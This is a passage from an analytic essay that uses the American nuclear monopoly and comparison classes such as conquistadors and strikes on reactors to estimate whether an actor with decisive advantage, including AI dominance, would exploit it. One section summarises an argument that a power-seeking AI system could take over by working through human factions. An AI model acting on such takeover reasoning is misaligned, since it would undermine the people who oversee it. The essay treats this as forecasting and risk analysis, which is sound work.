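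The two explanations also affect the forecast differently. Under Laplace's prior, an even chance that the United States was unable to dominate raises the probability that the next able actor will dominate from 33% to 44%, whoever that actor is. If the United States was certainly able and held back only because it was a democracy, the probability stays at 33% for another democracy and returns to its initial 50% for an autocracy.

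Truman's conscience, rather than democratic institutions, may have caused the restraint. A dictator with the same conscience might also have held back. If conscience was the cause, the lesson applies only to future holders of AI dominance who share it. An election does not guarantee such a leader, and a company or an AI system might lack that conscience even if it were based in a democracy.

We cannot tell from the American monopoly how much the form of government mattered, because there was no autocracy with a nuclear monopoly to compare it with. The United States in 1945 was a democracy, but it was also rich, protected by two oceans, newly victorious and led by Truman, and any of these might have made it less inclined to attack. Autocracies do not always attack either. Schweller mentions that France under Napoleon III stayed out of the 1866 war between Prussia and Austria over who would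 lead Germany.

Suppose that either all able actors share one propensity to exploit an advantage, or democracies and autocracies have separate propensities and we can learn nothing about one from the other. Someone who finds these possibilities equally likely, and starts with Laplace's prior for each propensity, should put the chance that an able autocracy exploits its advantage at 42% after the American case. This is the average of 33%, the chance if the propensity is shared, and 50%, the chance if the propensities are separate. The two possibilities remain equally likely because American restraint had a probability of one half under both.

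Even a second monopoly, held by a dictatorship, would have been only weak evidence about whether democracy matters. The probability that the two kinds of government have separate propensities to exploit a monopoly would have risen from 50% to 60% if the dictatorship had exploited its monopoly, and fallen to 43% if it had held back. To learn how much democracy matters, we would need many cases of monopolies held by each kind of government.

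### What government records can settle

Internal government records can show who proposed a preventive war, how far the proposal went and how people responded. They already show that the Joint Chiefs raised the question with Truman, because they marked the relevant paragraphs for him. They could also show whether he ever asked for a plan to strike first, or for an estimate of what a first strike would achieve. Any reply he gave to such a plan is the most likely place to find evidence that would confirm the moral explanation. Private remarks like the one to Lilienthal are valuable because Truman had less reason to make them for show, but in them he was talking about using the bomb, not rejecting a particular plan.

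Advocates of preventive war often disguised what they meant. Gentile thinks they did so because Americans were supposed never to strike first, so a historian who searches the files for the words "preventive war" will miss some of these advocates. Truman's silence is even harder to interpret. He may have found the idea too repugnant to discuss, or he may have known that he had too few bombs for it to matter. *Publishers Weekly* praised Wellerstein for "a remarkable act of reading between the lines", but the documents themselves do not settle the question.

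Two reviewers of Trachtenberg's essays doubted whether historians yet have enough documents to be very confident in many of his arguments, though more documents may come out. Robert Jervis, who introduced the discussion, cautioned that leaders often improvise under pressure and follow confused policies, so a historian who fits their actions into one coherent picture may be finding a plan that nobody had. Truman may never have weighed morality against advantage, because the shortage of bombs and the public's reluctance spared him the choice, in which case there is no decision for the documents to record.

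We also cannot learn from any record what someone else would have done in Truman's place. Levy notes that a leader's personality and appetite for risk are hard to measure even in a single historical case, and here we would have to measure them in people who never held the monopoly. We can learn a good deal from Soviet archives about how Stalin reacted to the American bomb, but not what he would have done with a monopoly of his own.

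## How long the monopoly was expected to last, and what hindsight does

The longer a president expects to be the only one with atomic bombs, the longer he can put off deciding what to do with them. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, but nearly everyone in Washington expected it to last longer. Their restraint is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had known the real date.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

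The historian Michael Gordin, writing in Asterisk, collects many of the early guesses. The table adds the later intelligence estimates.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Leslie Groves, to the War Department | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 5 to 20 years |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, to the House | Perhaps 6 years |
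| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years |
| October 1946 | Intelligence estimate | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least 4 more years, possibly after 1970 |
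| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of several agencies | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone else, but his forecasts were among the worst. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and doubted that a country wrecked by war could build a new industry. He also knew that an Anglo-American trust had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later called this a bad guess.

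Gordin points out that Groves was right about the obstacles. The shortage of uranium and the ruined economy did slow the Soviet programme, but Groves had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force the whole country to work around them. Gordin also notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Few specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so they could keep repeating the number without feeling they had been wrong.

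Intelligence analysts' early estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb were more accurate than their later ones. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the error to their reliance on prewar geological surveys for figures on Soviet uranium and on the American project as a timetable. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946. They also had help from spies and German scientists, and they knew from the start that a bomb could work.

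The analysts had evidence that their uranium figures were too low. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts relied on the geological evidence instead, and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. The CIA's July 1948 memo to Truman, printed in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, said that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947.

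By July 1949 the government had definite proof that the Soviets were making heavy water, which some reactors need to produce plutonium. According to a covering note from the State Department, military planners used the estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb and wanted to be safe, so the estimates assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Even so, the earliest date that the committee thought possible was almost a year after the first Soviet test.

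### Disbelief

On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters (Burr, 2009). History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* describes the cautious report that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman on 9 September. On 20 September, when government scientists were already sure that an atomic explosion had occurred, one CIA office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

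Truman waited until 23 September to tell the public about the Soviet atomic test. He later told his aide George Elsey that the British had been about to devalue the pound, and he thought two shocks at once would be too much. He also "wanted to be sure", according to Elsey's notes, which survive with the text of the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949). The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes an account of high-level doubters who "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the monopoly was over and needed more intelligence to be persuaded. The institute adds that an AI rival might cross an important threshold without leaving evidence as clear as radioactive dust.

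In January 1953, days after leaving office, Truman himself told a reporter that he was not convinced the Russians had the bomb. Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads* reports that Congress's atomic energy committee replied that experts had never examined such clear evidence so thoroughly. Stars and Stripes' *Eisenhower Silent on Whether Soviet Has Workable Bomb* (1953) reports that the new president left the matter to the Atomic Energy Commission. If Truman had the same doubts while in office, fear of Soviet retaliation explains less of his caution during the Korean War.

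Most Americans had no such trouble believing it. According to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*, officials, the press and the public first reacted calmly because people had been reading predictions of nuclear war for four years.

### What a year of waiting costs

If the monopoly has the same chance of ending every year, its expected length in years is 1 divided by that chance. At 5% a year it would last 20 years on average, which was Groves's longest forecast, and at 25% it would last four. A leader thinking of using the monopoly to dominate a rival loses little by waiting a year in the first case and a great deal in the second.

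Waiting also had a potential benefit, because the American stockpile was growing and a later attack would have been more likely to succeed, provided the monopoly lasted. The table's illustrative figures are a 20% chance of success for an attack now and 30% after another year of growth in the arsenal.

| Yearly chance that the monopoly ends | Expected length | Chance that it is still there after four years | Chance of success if the leader waits a year |
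|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 81% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 4 years | 32% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 2 years | 6% | 15% |

Even a leader determined to attack should wait if the yearly chance is 5% or 25%, because both figures in the last column are above 20%. Attacking now becomes the better choice only when the yearly chance is above one in three. Waiting may also show that the rival is less dangerous than it looked, or the rival may accept an offer like the Baruch Plan.

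The actual forecasts made waiting look even less risky than a steady 25% would. The CIA's memo reached Truman two weeks into the Berlin blockade, when some of his advisers wanted him to consider an atomic war plan. It called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Anyone who believed this would have been almost certain that the monopoly would survive another year, and would have expected the United States to have many more bombs by then. Given those beliefs, even a president who meant to destroy the Soviet programme by force should probably have held off in 1948. A president who found the idea appalling would also have held off, so we can't tell the two apart from the absence of an attack.

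Bayes's rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that half of the actors who intend to exploit a lead wait more than four years because the lead seems long. The probability of seeing no exploitation in those four years is then 0.6 under hypothesis A (a 0.8 propensity to exploit) and 0.9 under hypothesis B (0.2). The likelihood ratio in favor of B falls from 4 to 1.5, the same as if there were no such delay but only an even chance that the United States was able to dominate. If both assumptions hold, the ratio is about 1.2.

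But a leader who planned to strike before mid-1950 should have been preparing by 1948, because the United States would have needed time to build bombs, train crews and find targets. It was building bombs and training crews by then, but its war plans were for a war that the Soviets started, so these preparations do not show whether Truman was putting off a strike. Some Americans did feel pressed for time. Groves wrote in 1946 about destroying any foreign atomic programme, although he thought a Soviet bomb was many years away.

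### The shrinking lead, 1949 to 1954

After the Soviet test, the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union, but its leaders knew that their advantage was temporary. If they had held back earlier only because there seemed to be plenty of time, starting a war should have become more attractive to them.

In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American aims in light of the Soviet bomb and the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, considered continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a faster build-up of strength, and recommended the build-up. It said that American military capability was declining relative to the Soviet Union's. It also said that the United States probably had enough force to deliver a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war, but was "not prepared to threaten the use of our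 present atomic superiority" to get agreements out of Moscow. This is useful evidence of restraint, because *NSC 68* treated the superiority as temporary and still ruled out using it for coercion.

Others wanted to act while they could. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech.

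Marc Trachtenberg's essay "A 'Wasting Asset'" is the main study of this period. Many American officials saw their nuclear advantage as a wasting asset, meaning one that loses value with time. Trachtenberg argues that worry about the shifting balance influenced policy far beyond the few people who openly called for preventive war. In 1950 and 1951, with rearmament only beginning, American leaders thought they were too weak to risk a wider war. By 1953 the build-up had given them another large lead, which they also expected to lose, and they became more willing to escalate in Korea.

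In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union first tested a thermonuclear weapon, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the burden of an endless arms race. He said the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the country's principles.

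Eisenhower's government settled the question in January 1955, when it adopted NSC 5501, a policy paper that rejected preventive war and any action meant to provoke a war. Moral objections like Ridgway's and the need to keep allies contributed to the decision, but the main reason was probably that Soviet weapons would soon be able to do terrible damage to American cities. Eisenhower also doubted that winning would be worth much. In 1954 he told a group of officers that victory would leave a ruined and starving region from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government, and asked what anyone would do with it.

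This period supports the pessimist's suspicion that a shrinking lead makes preventive war more tempting. During the monopoly, the idea had come mostly from generals and outside advocates, but now a president raised it in his own letter. The United States still did not attack, and an optimist can fairly count that as a second case of restraint. This second case is somewhat more independent of the first than Truman's decisions were of one another, because a different president from a different party made the final choice.

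This case is weaker evidence than the first about actors able to dominate their rivals, though, because the rival now had atomic bombs too. In October 1949 the American air force thought Soviet bombers could already attack the northwestern United States and return home. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The Americans had expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, and now they overestimated what the Soviets could do with it. That overestimate may have caused some of their restraint.

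The Soviets worried about the same period. Gordin thinks they did not announce their test partly because they feared the news would lead the Americans to strike before the Soviet Union could build up a stockpile. Yet in November 1947, before the test, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had hinted that the Soviets already knew how to make a bomb, which might have discouraged an American attack.

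### Hindsight bias

Knowing how events turned out makes them seem more predictable than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in experiments published in 1975. In one, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war had ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different one of the outcomes had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

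Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The corresponding averages were 21% and 38% for a Gurkha victory, 32% and 48% for a stalemate without a peace settlement, and 12% and 27% for a stalemate with one. On average, believing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by about 18 percentage points. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without reading it, or as students who had not read it would. Their estimates were still too high, so they could not simply set aside what they knew.

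People began describing the Soviet bomb as predictable almost immediately. In his announcement, Truman said that his government had "always" taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account (Truman Library, 1949). In October Hillenkoetter told Congress's atomic energy committee that he didn't think the CIA had been taken by surprise, because its estimate was wrong by only a few months. The chairman, Brien McMahon, then read out the estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman and Hillenkoetter both had reputations to protect, so their claims may have been excuses more than sincere errors of memory.

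Hindsight bias mostly favours the optimistic argument. American leaders had forecasts suggesting there was time to spare, but someone who knows that the monopoly lasted four years can easily imagine that they knew it was about to end and held back on principle. If their restraint looks inevitable, it is also natural to credit something lasting, such as the American character or a norm that will also bind the next leader. The discussions of 1945 to 1954 don't fit that account very well.

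The bias can also favour the risk argument. If restraint seems predictable whatever one believes about human nature, it is hardly evidence of anything. Suppose hindsight adds 18 percentage points to the probability of restraint under both hypotheses, from 0.2 to 0.38 under A and from 0.8 to 0.98 under B. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 2.6, so a pessimist who reasons this way will learn too little from the case. The first effect is probably more important, since few people who cite the monopoly work out likelihood ratios.

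### Outcome bias

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) studied a related error, *outcome bias*, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and probably lengthen his life, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the decision more highly when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the risk was the same. When asked, students said that the outcome should not affect such ratings.

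The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't prove that the decision not to attack the Soviet Union was wise, though it may well have been. If someone in 1948 had reasonably thought that letting the Soviets get the bomb carried a 20% risk of a later nuclear war, we would have to count that risk in judging the decision, even though the war would probably never come. For the same reason, the peaceful end of the Cold War doesn't show that von Neumann's advice was foolish. To judge his advice, we would have to compare the danger as it looked at the time with the certain horror of what he proposed.

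Baron and Hershey also found that students rated a gamble more highly when the option the gambler had rejected turned out badly. Nobody saw how an American attack in the 1940s would have turned out, so people imagine it. Someone who imagines Soviet troops in Paris and years of war will think much better of Truman's restraint than someone who imagines Stalin giving in to an ultimatum.

Outcome bias usually helps the optimist, who infers good judgement from a good result and then expects the next leader to judge equally well. It can also lead both sides to underestimate how reasonable an attack may look to an actor who does not know what will happen. But the bias can work against restraint too, because losing the monopoly had bad consequences. Burr reports that the Soviet bomb helped embolden Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. A future leader who blames that war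 on American patience might make the same error and decide not to be patient.

### Selection by survival

The third distortion is survivorship bias. If restraint in the 1940s had led to an all-out nuclear war in the 1960s or 1980s, far fewer people would be alive to write about it, and they would be unlikely to praise Truman's wisdom. People who discuss the monopoly today necessarily live in a world where restraint did not lead to such a war, whether because it was safe or because it was lucky.

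Suppose that the risk of such a war was either 10% or 50%, and that it would have left only a tenth as many people able to debate the question. The probability of peace was then 90% or 50%, respectively, so observing peace would ordinarily favour the lower risk by a ratio of 1.8. But 99% of the people who might be debating the question would find themselves in a peaceful world if the risk was 10%, and 91% would if it was 50%. If we treat ourselves as chosen at random from those people, the ratio is only about 1.1, and we can learn almost nothing from peace about how dangerous the Cold War was.

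Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. Some would also give more weight to the hypothesis under which more people exist to ask the question, and that adjustment returns the ratio to 1.8.

Selection by survival favours the optimistic argument by making it seem safe to leave an advantage unused. It also hides a motive that matters to the risk argument, since a leader who expects disaster if rivals catch up has a reason to dominate them even without greed for power. Selection has much less effect on our estimate of whether actors who can dominate do so, because an American attack in 1947, with thirteen bombs, would have left plenty of historians alive to record it.

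## Which other cases belong in the comparison

The American monopoly is a single case, so both pessimists and optimists look for others like it, but it resembles many kinds of case. The United States of the late 1940s was a nuclear state with a non-nuclear rival. It was also the strongest power of its day, and some of its generals wanted to bomb a foreign weapons programme. Each description puts it in a different *reference class*, a set of cases similar enough for their record to inform a judgement about another one. The records of these classes differ.

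Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose an insurer has a customer who is sixty, smokes and runs marathons. The share of people who live to ninety differs among sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and she belongs to all three groups. Many people regard this as a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as a rate within a group. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that other interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. Someone using Bayes's rule still has to decide which cases should shape the prior.

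According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statisticians can reduce the reference class problem when they make a great many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for one individual. A forecast about the next actor able to dominate its rivals is a single prediction of that kind.

We can still compare plausible classes by counting how many members of each exploited an advantage over a rival. We first leave the American monopoly out of the counts, then add it to see how much it changes them.

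### Nuclear states and their non-nuclear rivals

The most obvious cases to include are all the states that had nuclear weapons while a rival had none. Nine states besides the United States have built them: the Soviet Union (later Russia), Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa gave its bombs up, and none of the nine has used them to conquer or disarm a rival. By Laplace's rule, zero in nine cases implies a 1/11 chance, or 9%, that the next such state would do so.

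That figure is too low. Most of these states could not have dominated anyone, often because a stronger nuclear power protected the rival, as the United States protects South Korea. The cases are also closely related, since all nine governments faced the same Cold War alliances and horror of nuclear war. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, the nine count as 1.8 independent cases and the forecast rises to 26%. Russia is also hard to code because it invaded Ukraine in 2022 with conventional forces but used nuclear threats to discourage others from intervening. Counting that as exploitation makes the record one in nine and the forecast 18%, before any adjustment for correlation.

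Political scientists have used larger samples to study a narrower question, whether nuclear weapons help a state get what it demands. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) analyses 210 *compellent threats* from 1918 to 2001. A compellent threat is a demand that another state change the status quo, backed by a threat of force. The study counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and those without them 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%, compared with 33% for all other threats.

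Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference in success between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that nuclear weapons add little to a threat, but do not claim that the weapons weaken it. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it. Using one would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and targets know that most demands are not worth that. Iran kept its American hostages in 1979 despite a US ultimatum, and Argentina stayed in the Falklands in 1982 despite a British one.

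Two other studies reached the opposite conclusion. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) looked at international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and that these crises were shorter. Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win, but his sample consists of 52 pairs of states in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, so it does not belong in this comparison.

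Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior data set, as did Beardsley and Asal, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its crises contain no coercive threat. The data set records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. Many studies also treat the 1991 Gulf War as a success for American coercion, although Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that scholars had used the data set he chose for years, while Sechser's was new and untested.

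A separate argument on Duck of Minerva would apply even to perfect data. If strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time, comparing success rates would miss that strong states gain three times as much from each success. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for something similar and found that nuclear challengers were less likely than others to make demands over territory or leadership (51% against 72%). This makes it less likely that nuclear states failed because they picked the hardest fights, but it doesn't measure how much they demanded within each dispute.

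Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, think both camps have mostly studied non-nuclear threats made by nuclear states. Of about fifty threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only six included an explicit or implicit threat to use nuclear weapons. The share is 6% in Beardsley and Asal's data and 17% in Kroenig's. In their own search of the period since 1945, Downes and Glaser found only ten nuclear compellent threats, of which three plausibly worked: those against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and China in 1969.

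Downes and Glaser explain the mixed results by which targets stay in a crisis. A target that can see a nuclear threat coming will give way early unless it cares a great deal about the issue, so the targets that remain are the stubborn ones. The nuclear balance should matter more when the threat is a surprise, as it was for Japan. They keep this distinction between expected and surprise threats in the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026). A target might also concede before anyone threatens it, which would leave no crisis to count, but they know of no such concession large enough to matter.

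*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) describes the results of these statistical studies as conflicting, and they do not settle how useful nuclear weapons are for coercion. For the monopoly, they are mainly evidence about *q*, the ability. If threats from nuclear states have often failed to free a ship's crew or reopen a canal, Stalin would probably have been hard to persuade to give up his bomb project with an ultimatum. But such an ultimatum would have been an explicit nuclear threat, and the data contain very few of those. Downes and Glaser's list contains no American threat of that kind against the Soviet Union during the monopoly, because they classify the Berlin deployment as deterrence.

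### Small forces with better weapons

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at the research group AI Impacts, chose a very different class of cases. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) describes three expeditions in which a small force with somewhat better technology overcame much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor in an ambush. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized enough ports around the Indian Ocean to carry out a Portuguese plan to control its trade.

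All three used their advantage to dominate, so Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that the next such case would too. Afonso fits slightly less well because he wanted the ports and left the inland empires alone, but he did try to make Portugal's control of the trade permanent.

The usual objection is that technology did not win these wars. When a participant in the reading group that Grace opened in 2014 proposed Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, others replied that disease had contributed much to the victories and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo's account supports the point about rebels, since it gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies at the final assault on the capital. Smallpox was spreading through Mexico at the time, and the Incas were in the middle of a plague and a civil war.

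Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential but thinks they strengthen his case. He argues that an AI system seeking power could also work through human factions and still be in charge at the end. He attributes the conquests to a moderate lead in technology combined with diplomatic and strategic skill, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and gone home.

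He changed his mind twice about disease. After readers objected, he added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso is his best evidence here, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso achieved the least, so it remains unclear whether a small force could have taken a whole empire without an epidemic.

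Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, and found him because he predicted that there must be a third story like the other two from around that time. That prediction is a fair test of whether such conquests happened more than twice, but not of how often people with an advantage use it. He was searching for conquests, so he could not have found a captain who had better guns and was content to trade.

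He also says that the conquistadors did not fail many times for each success. But some did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast in 1520, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico alive. An expedition like that lowers our estimate of what a small force can do, but it is also another example of a small force willing to attempt conquest.

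This willingness is the main weakness of the class for estimating *p*, the propensity. These men crossed an ocean to get rich by force, in an age when a successful conqueror could expect titles and land. Cortés was even defying his superiors, who sent an army to arrest him. Because the men on all three expeditions had already decided on conquest, we can learn a good deal from them about what such people can achieve with a moderate lead, but very little about how many of those with a lead will decide on conquest.

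### Attacks on rivals' weapons programmes

Groves wanted to destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Later governments also had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme, so those that seriously considered it form a third class of cases.

The American deliberations about China come closest to the 1940s. In July 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's bomb project, without success. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later. By then the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and China could not strike American cities. Johnson's restraint therefore cannot be explained by a shortage of bombs, which is what makes Truman's so hard to interpret. State Department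 planners had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the political cost and military risk of an attack. For optimists, 1964 is a clearer example of restraint than 1947, at least when it comes to stopping a rival's programme.

The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, after the two countries fought on their border. According to Downes and Glaser, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites in June, and in August Soviet officials asked other countries how they would react to a real attack. China returned to border negotiations, and the Soviet Union did not strike. Unlike the other targets in this class, China already had nuclear weapons.

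The more recent cases ended in attacks. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed some of its leading scientists, and the United States joined nine days later. Any later strikes on Iran belong to the same case because the governments, the target and the motive are the same. For the same reason, Truman's four years of decisions do not count as four observations.

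Three attacks in five cases give a forecast of 57%. But Israel took part in all three attacks. If its decisions had a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.15 independent decisions, and the forecast falls to 42%. The list of cases may also be incomplete, because a government can hide a plan it never carried out more easily than an air raid. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but did not, and including that case makes the record three attacks in six.

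Bombing a reactor also falls far short of dominating a country. Israel's 1981 raid killed about a dozen people and left Iraq's government and army intact. Israel is widely believed to be the only nuclear power in its region, and its raids helped keep it the only one, so they count as a limited form of exploitation. But they did not reliably preserve the advantage. Iraq began a larger secret programme after 1981, and the attacks of June 2025 left inspectors unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

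Still, these cases offer evidence that the monopoly could not about how an attacker's expected losses affect its decision to strike. The two attacks that nobody carried out would have meant war with a huge country. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria were quick, used conventional weapons and risked little retaliation. This fits Bostrom's argument that a power is more likely to strike when it expects to lose little by doing so. The bombing of Iran fits less well, since Iran fired missiles back for days, but Israel had weakened Iran's defences and allies beforehand. The attackers in all three cases were democracies, which is consistent with Schweller's thesis because it covers only wars against strong opponents.

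### Dominant powers that did not conquer

Optimists favour cases in which one power was much stronger than all others and left its rivals independent. The leading example is the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when no other country came near its combination of wealth, technology and military reach. It annexed none of its rivals, although it fought several wars, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

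Even after the Cold War, the United States had limited ability to dominate. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so disarming it by force was hardly an option. Sechser and Fuhrmann list five American threats that failed between 1993 and 2001: one each against the Bosnian Serbs, Serbia and Iraq, and two against Afghanistan. None of these opponents had nuclear weapons. The demands included readmitting weapons inspectors and handing over Osama bin Laden. If the strongest state in the world could not get these things through threats, its failure to rule the world is weaker evidence of good character than it seems.

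Ming China is an older candidate. Between 1405 and 1433, Admiral Zheng He led seven voyages across the Indian Ocean with fleets that no state there could match. He collected tribute and occasionally removed a ruler, but he founded no colonies. The court then ended the voyages. Less than a century later, Afonso de Albuquerque of Portugal arrived in the same ocean with a much smaller force and started taking ports. The contrast is evidence that a larger advantage need not lead to more conquest. But the emperor who launched the Ming voyages also annexed Vietnam in 1407, so China's restraint applied only at sea.

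With no exploitation in two cases, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of it in the next. That number is worthless as a forecast, because the class excludes any power that had conquered its rivals. A fairer comparison would include every power that was much stronger than its rivals, whatever it did next. It would include Rome, which destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, half a century after defeating Hannibal, when Carthage was no longer a serious threat. It would also include the Chinese state of Qin, which had conquered its six remaining rivals by 221 BC. Adding these two cases doubles the forecast to 50%, and a longer list would change it again.

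### How far the forecast moves

| Class | Members counted | Exploited | Forecast by Laplace's rule | With the American monopoly added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear states with non-nuclear rivals | Nine states other than the United States | 0 of 9 | 9% | 8% | Most were unable to dominate |
| Small forces with better weapons | Cortés, Pizarro, Afonso | 3 of 3 | 80% | 67% | All had set out to conquer |
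| Attacks on weapons programmes | China in 1964 and 1969, Iraq, Syria, Iran | 3 of 5 | 57% | 50% | A raid is much less than domination |
| Dominant powers that did not conquer | Ming China, the United States after 1991 | 0 of 2 | 25% | 20% | The rule of membership fixes the outcome |
| Dominant powers, whatever they did | The same two, Rome and Qin | 2 of 4 | 50% | 43% | A handful of examples chosen from memory |

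The forecast ranges from 9% to 80% depending on which class of cases we choose. Adding the monopoly, even if we treat it as a clear case of restraint, never changes the forecast by more than 13 percentage points. Two people who agree about every detail of the 1940s can therefore make very different forecasts if one is thinking of nuclear states and the other of conquistadors.

The conquests in the table all happened before 1600, while the cases of exploitation since 1945 are limited air attacks. Perhaps governments have become less willing to conquer, or nuclear weapons and stronger states have made conquest harder. The table cannot show which explanation is right. Its small selection also omits the colonial wars of the nineteenth century and both world wars, so it is not good evidence that conquest had become uncommon by 1600.

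### Selection on the outcome

All these counts depend on which events people record and remember. A conquest leaves ruins, treaties and a new government, but an unused advantage may leave nothing, and often nobody at the time describes it as an advantage. Choosing cases by how they turned out, called *selection on the outcome*, can badly distort a rate even when every recorded fact is correct.

Suppose that 20 actors were able to dominate their rivals and 5 of them did so, a true rate of 25%. Historians know about all 5 conquests but only one in five of the unused advantages, which makes 3. In the history books, 5 of 8 able actors exploited their advantage, or 63%. In general, if *u* is the chance that an unused advantage enters the record, and every conquest enters it, then

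recorded odds of exploitation = true odds / *u*

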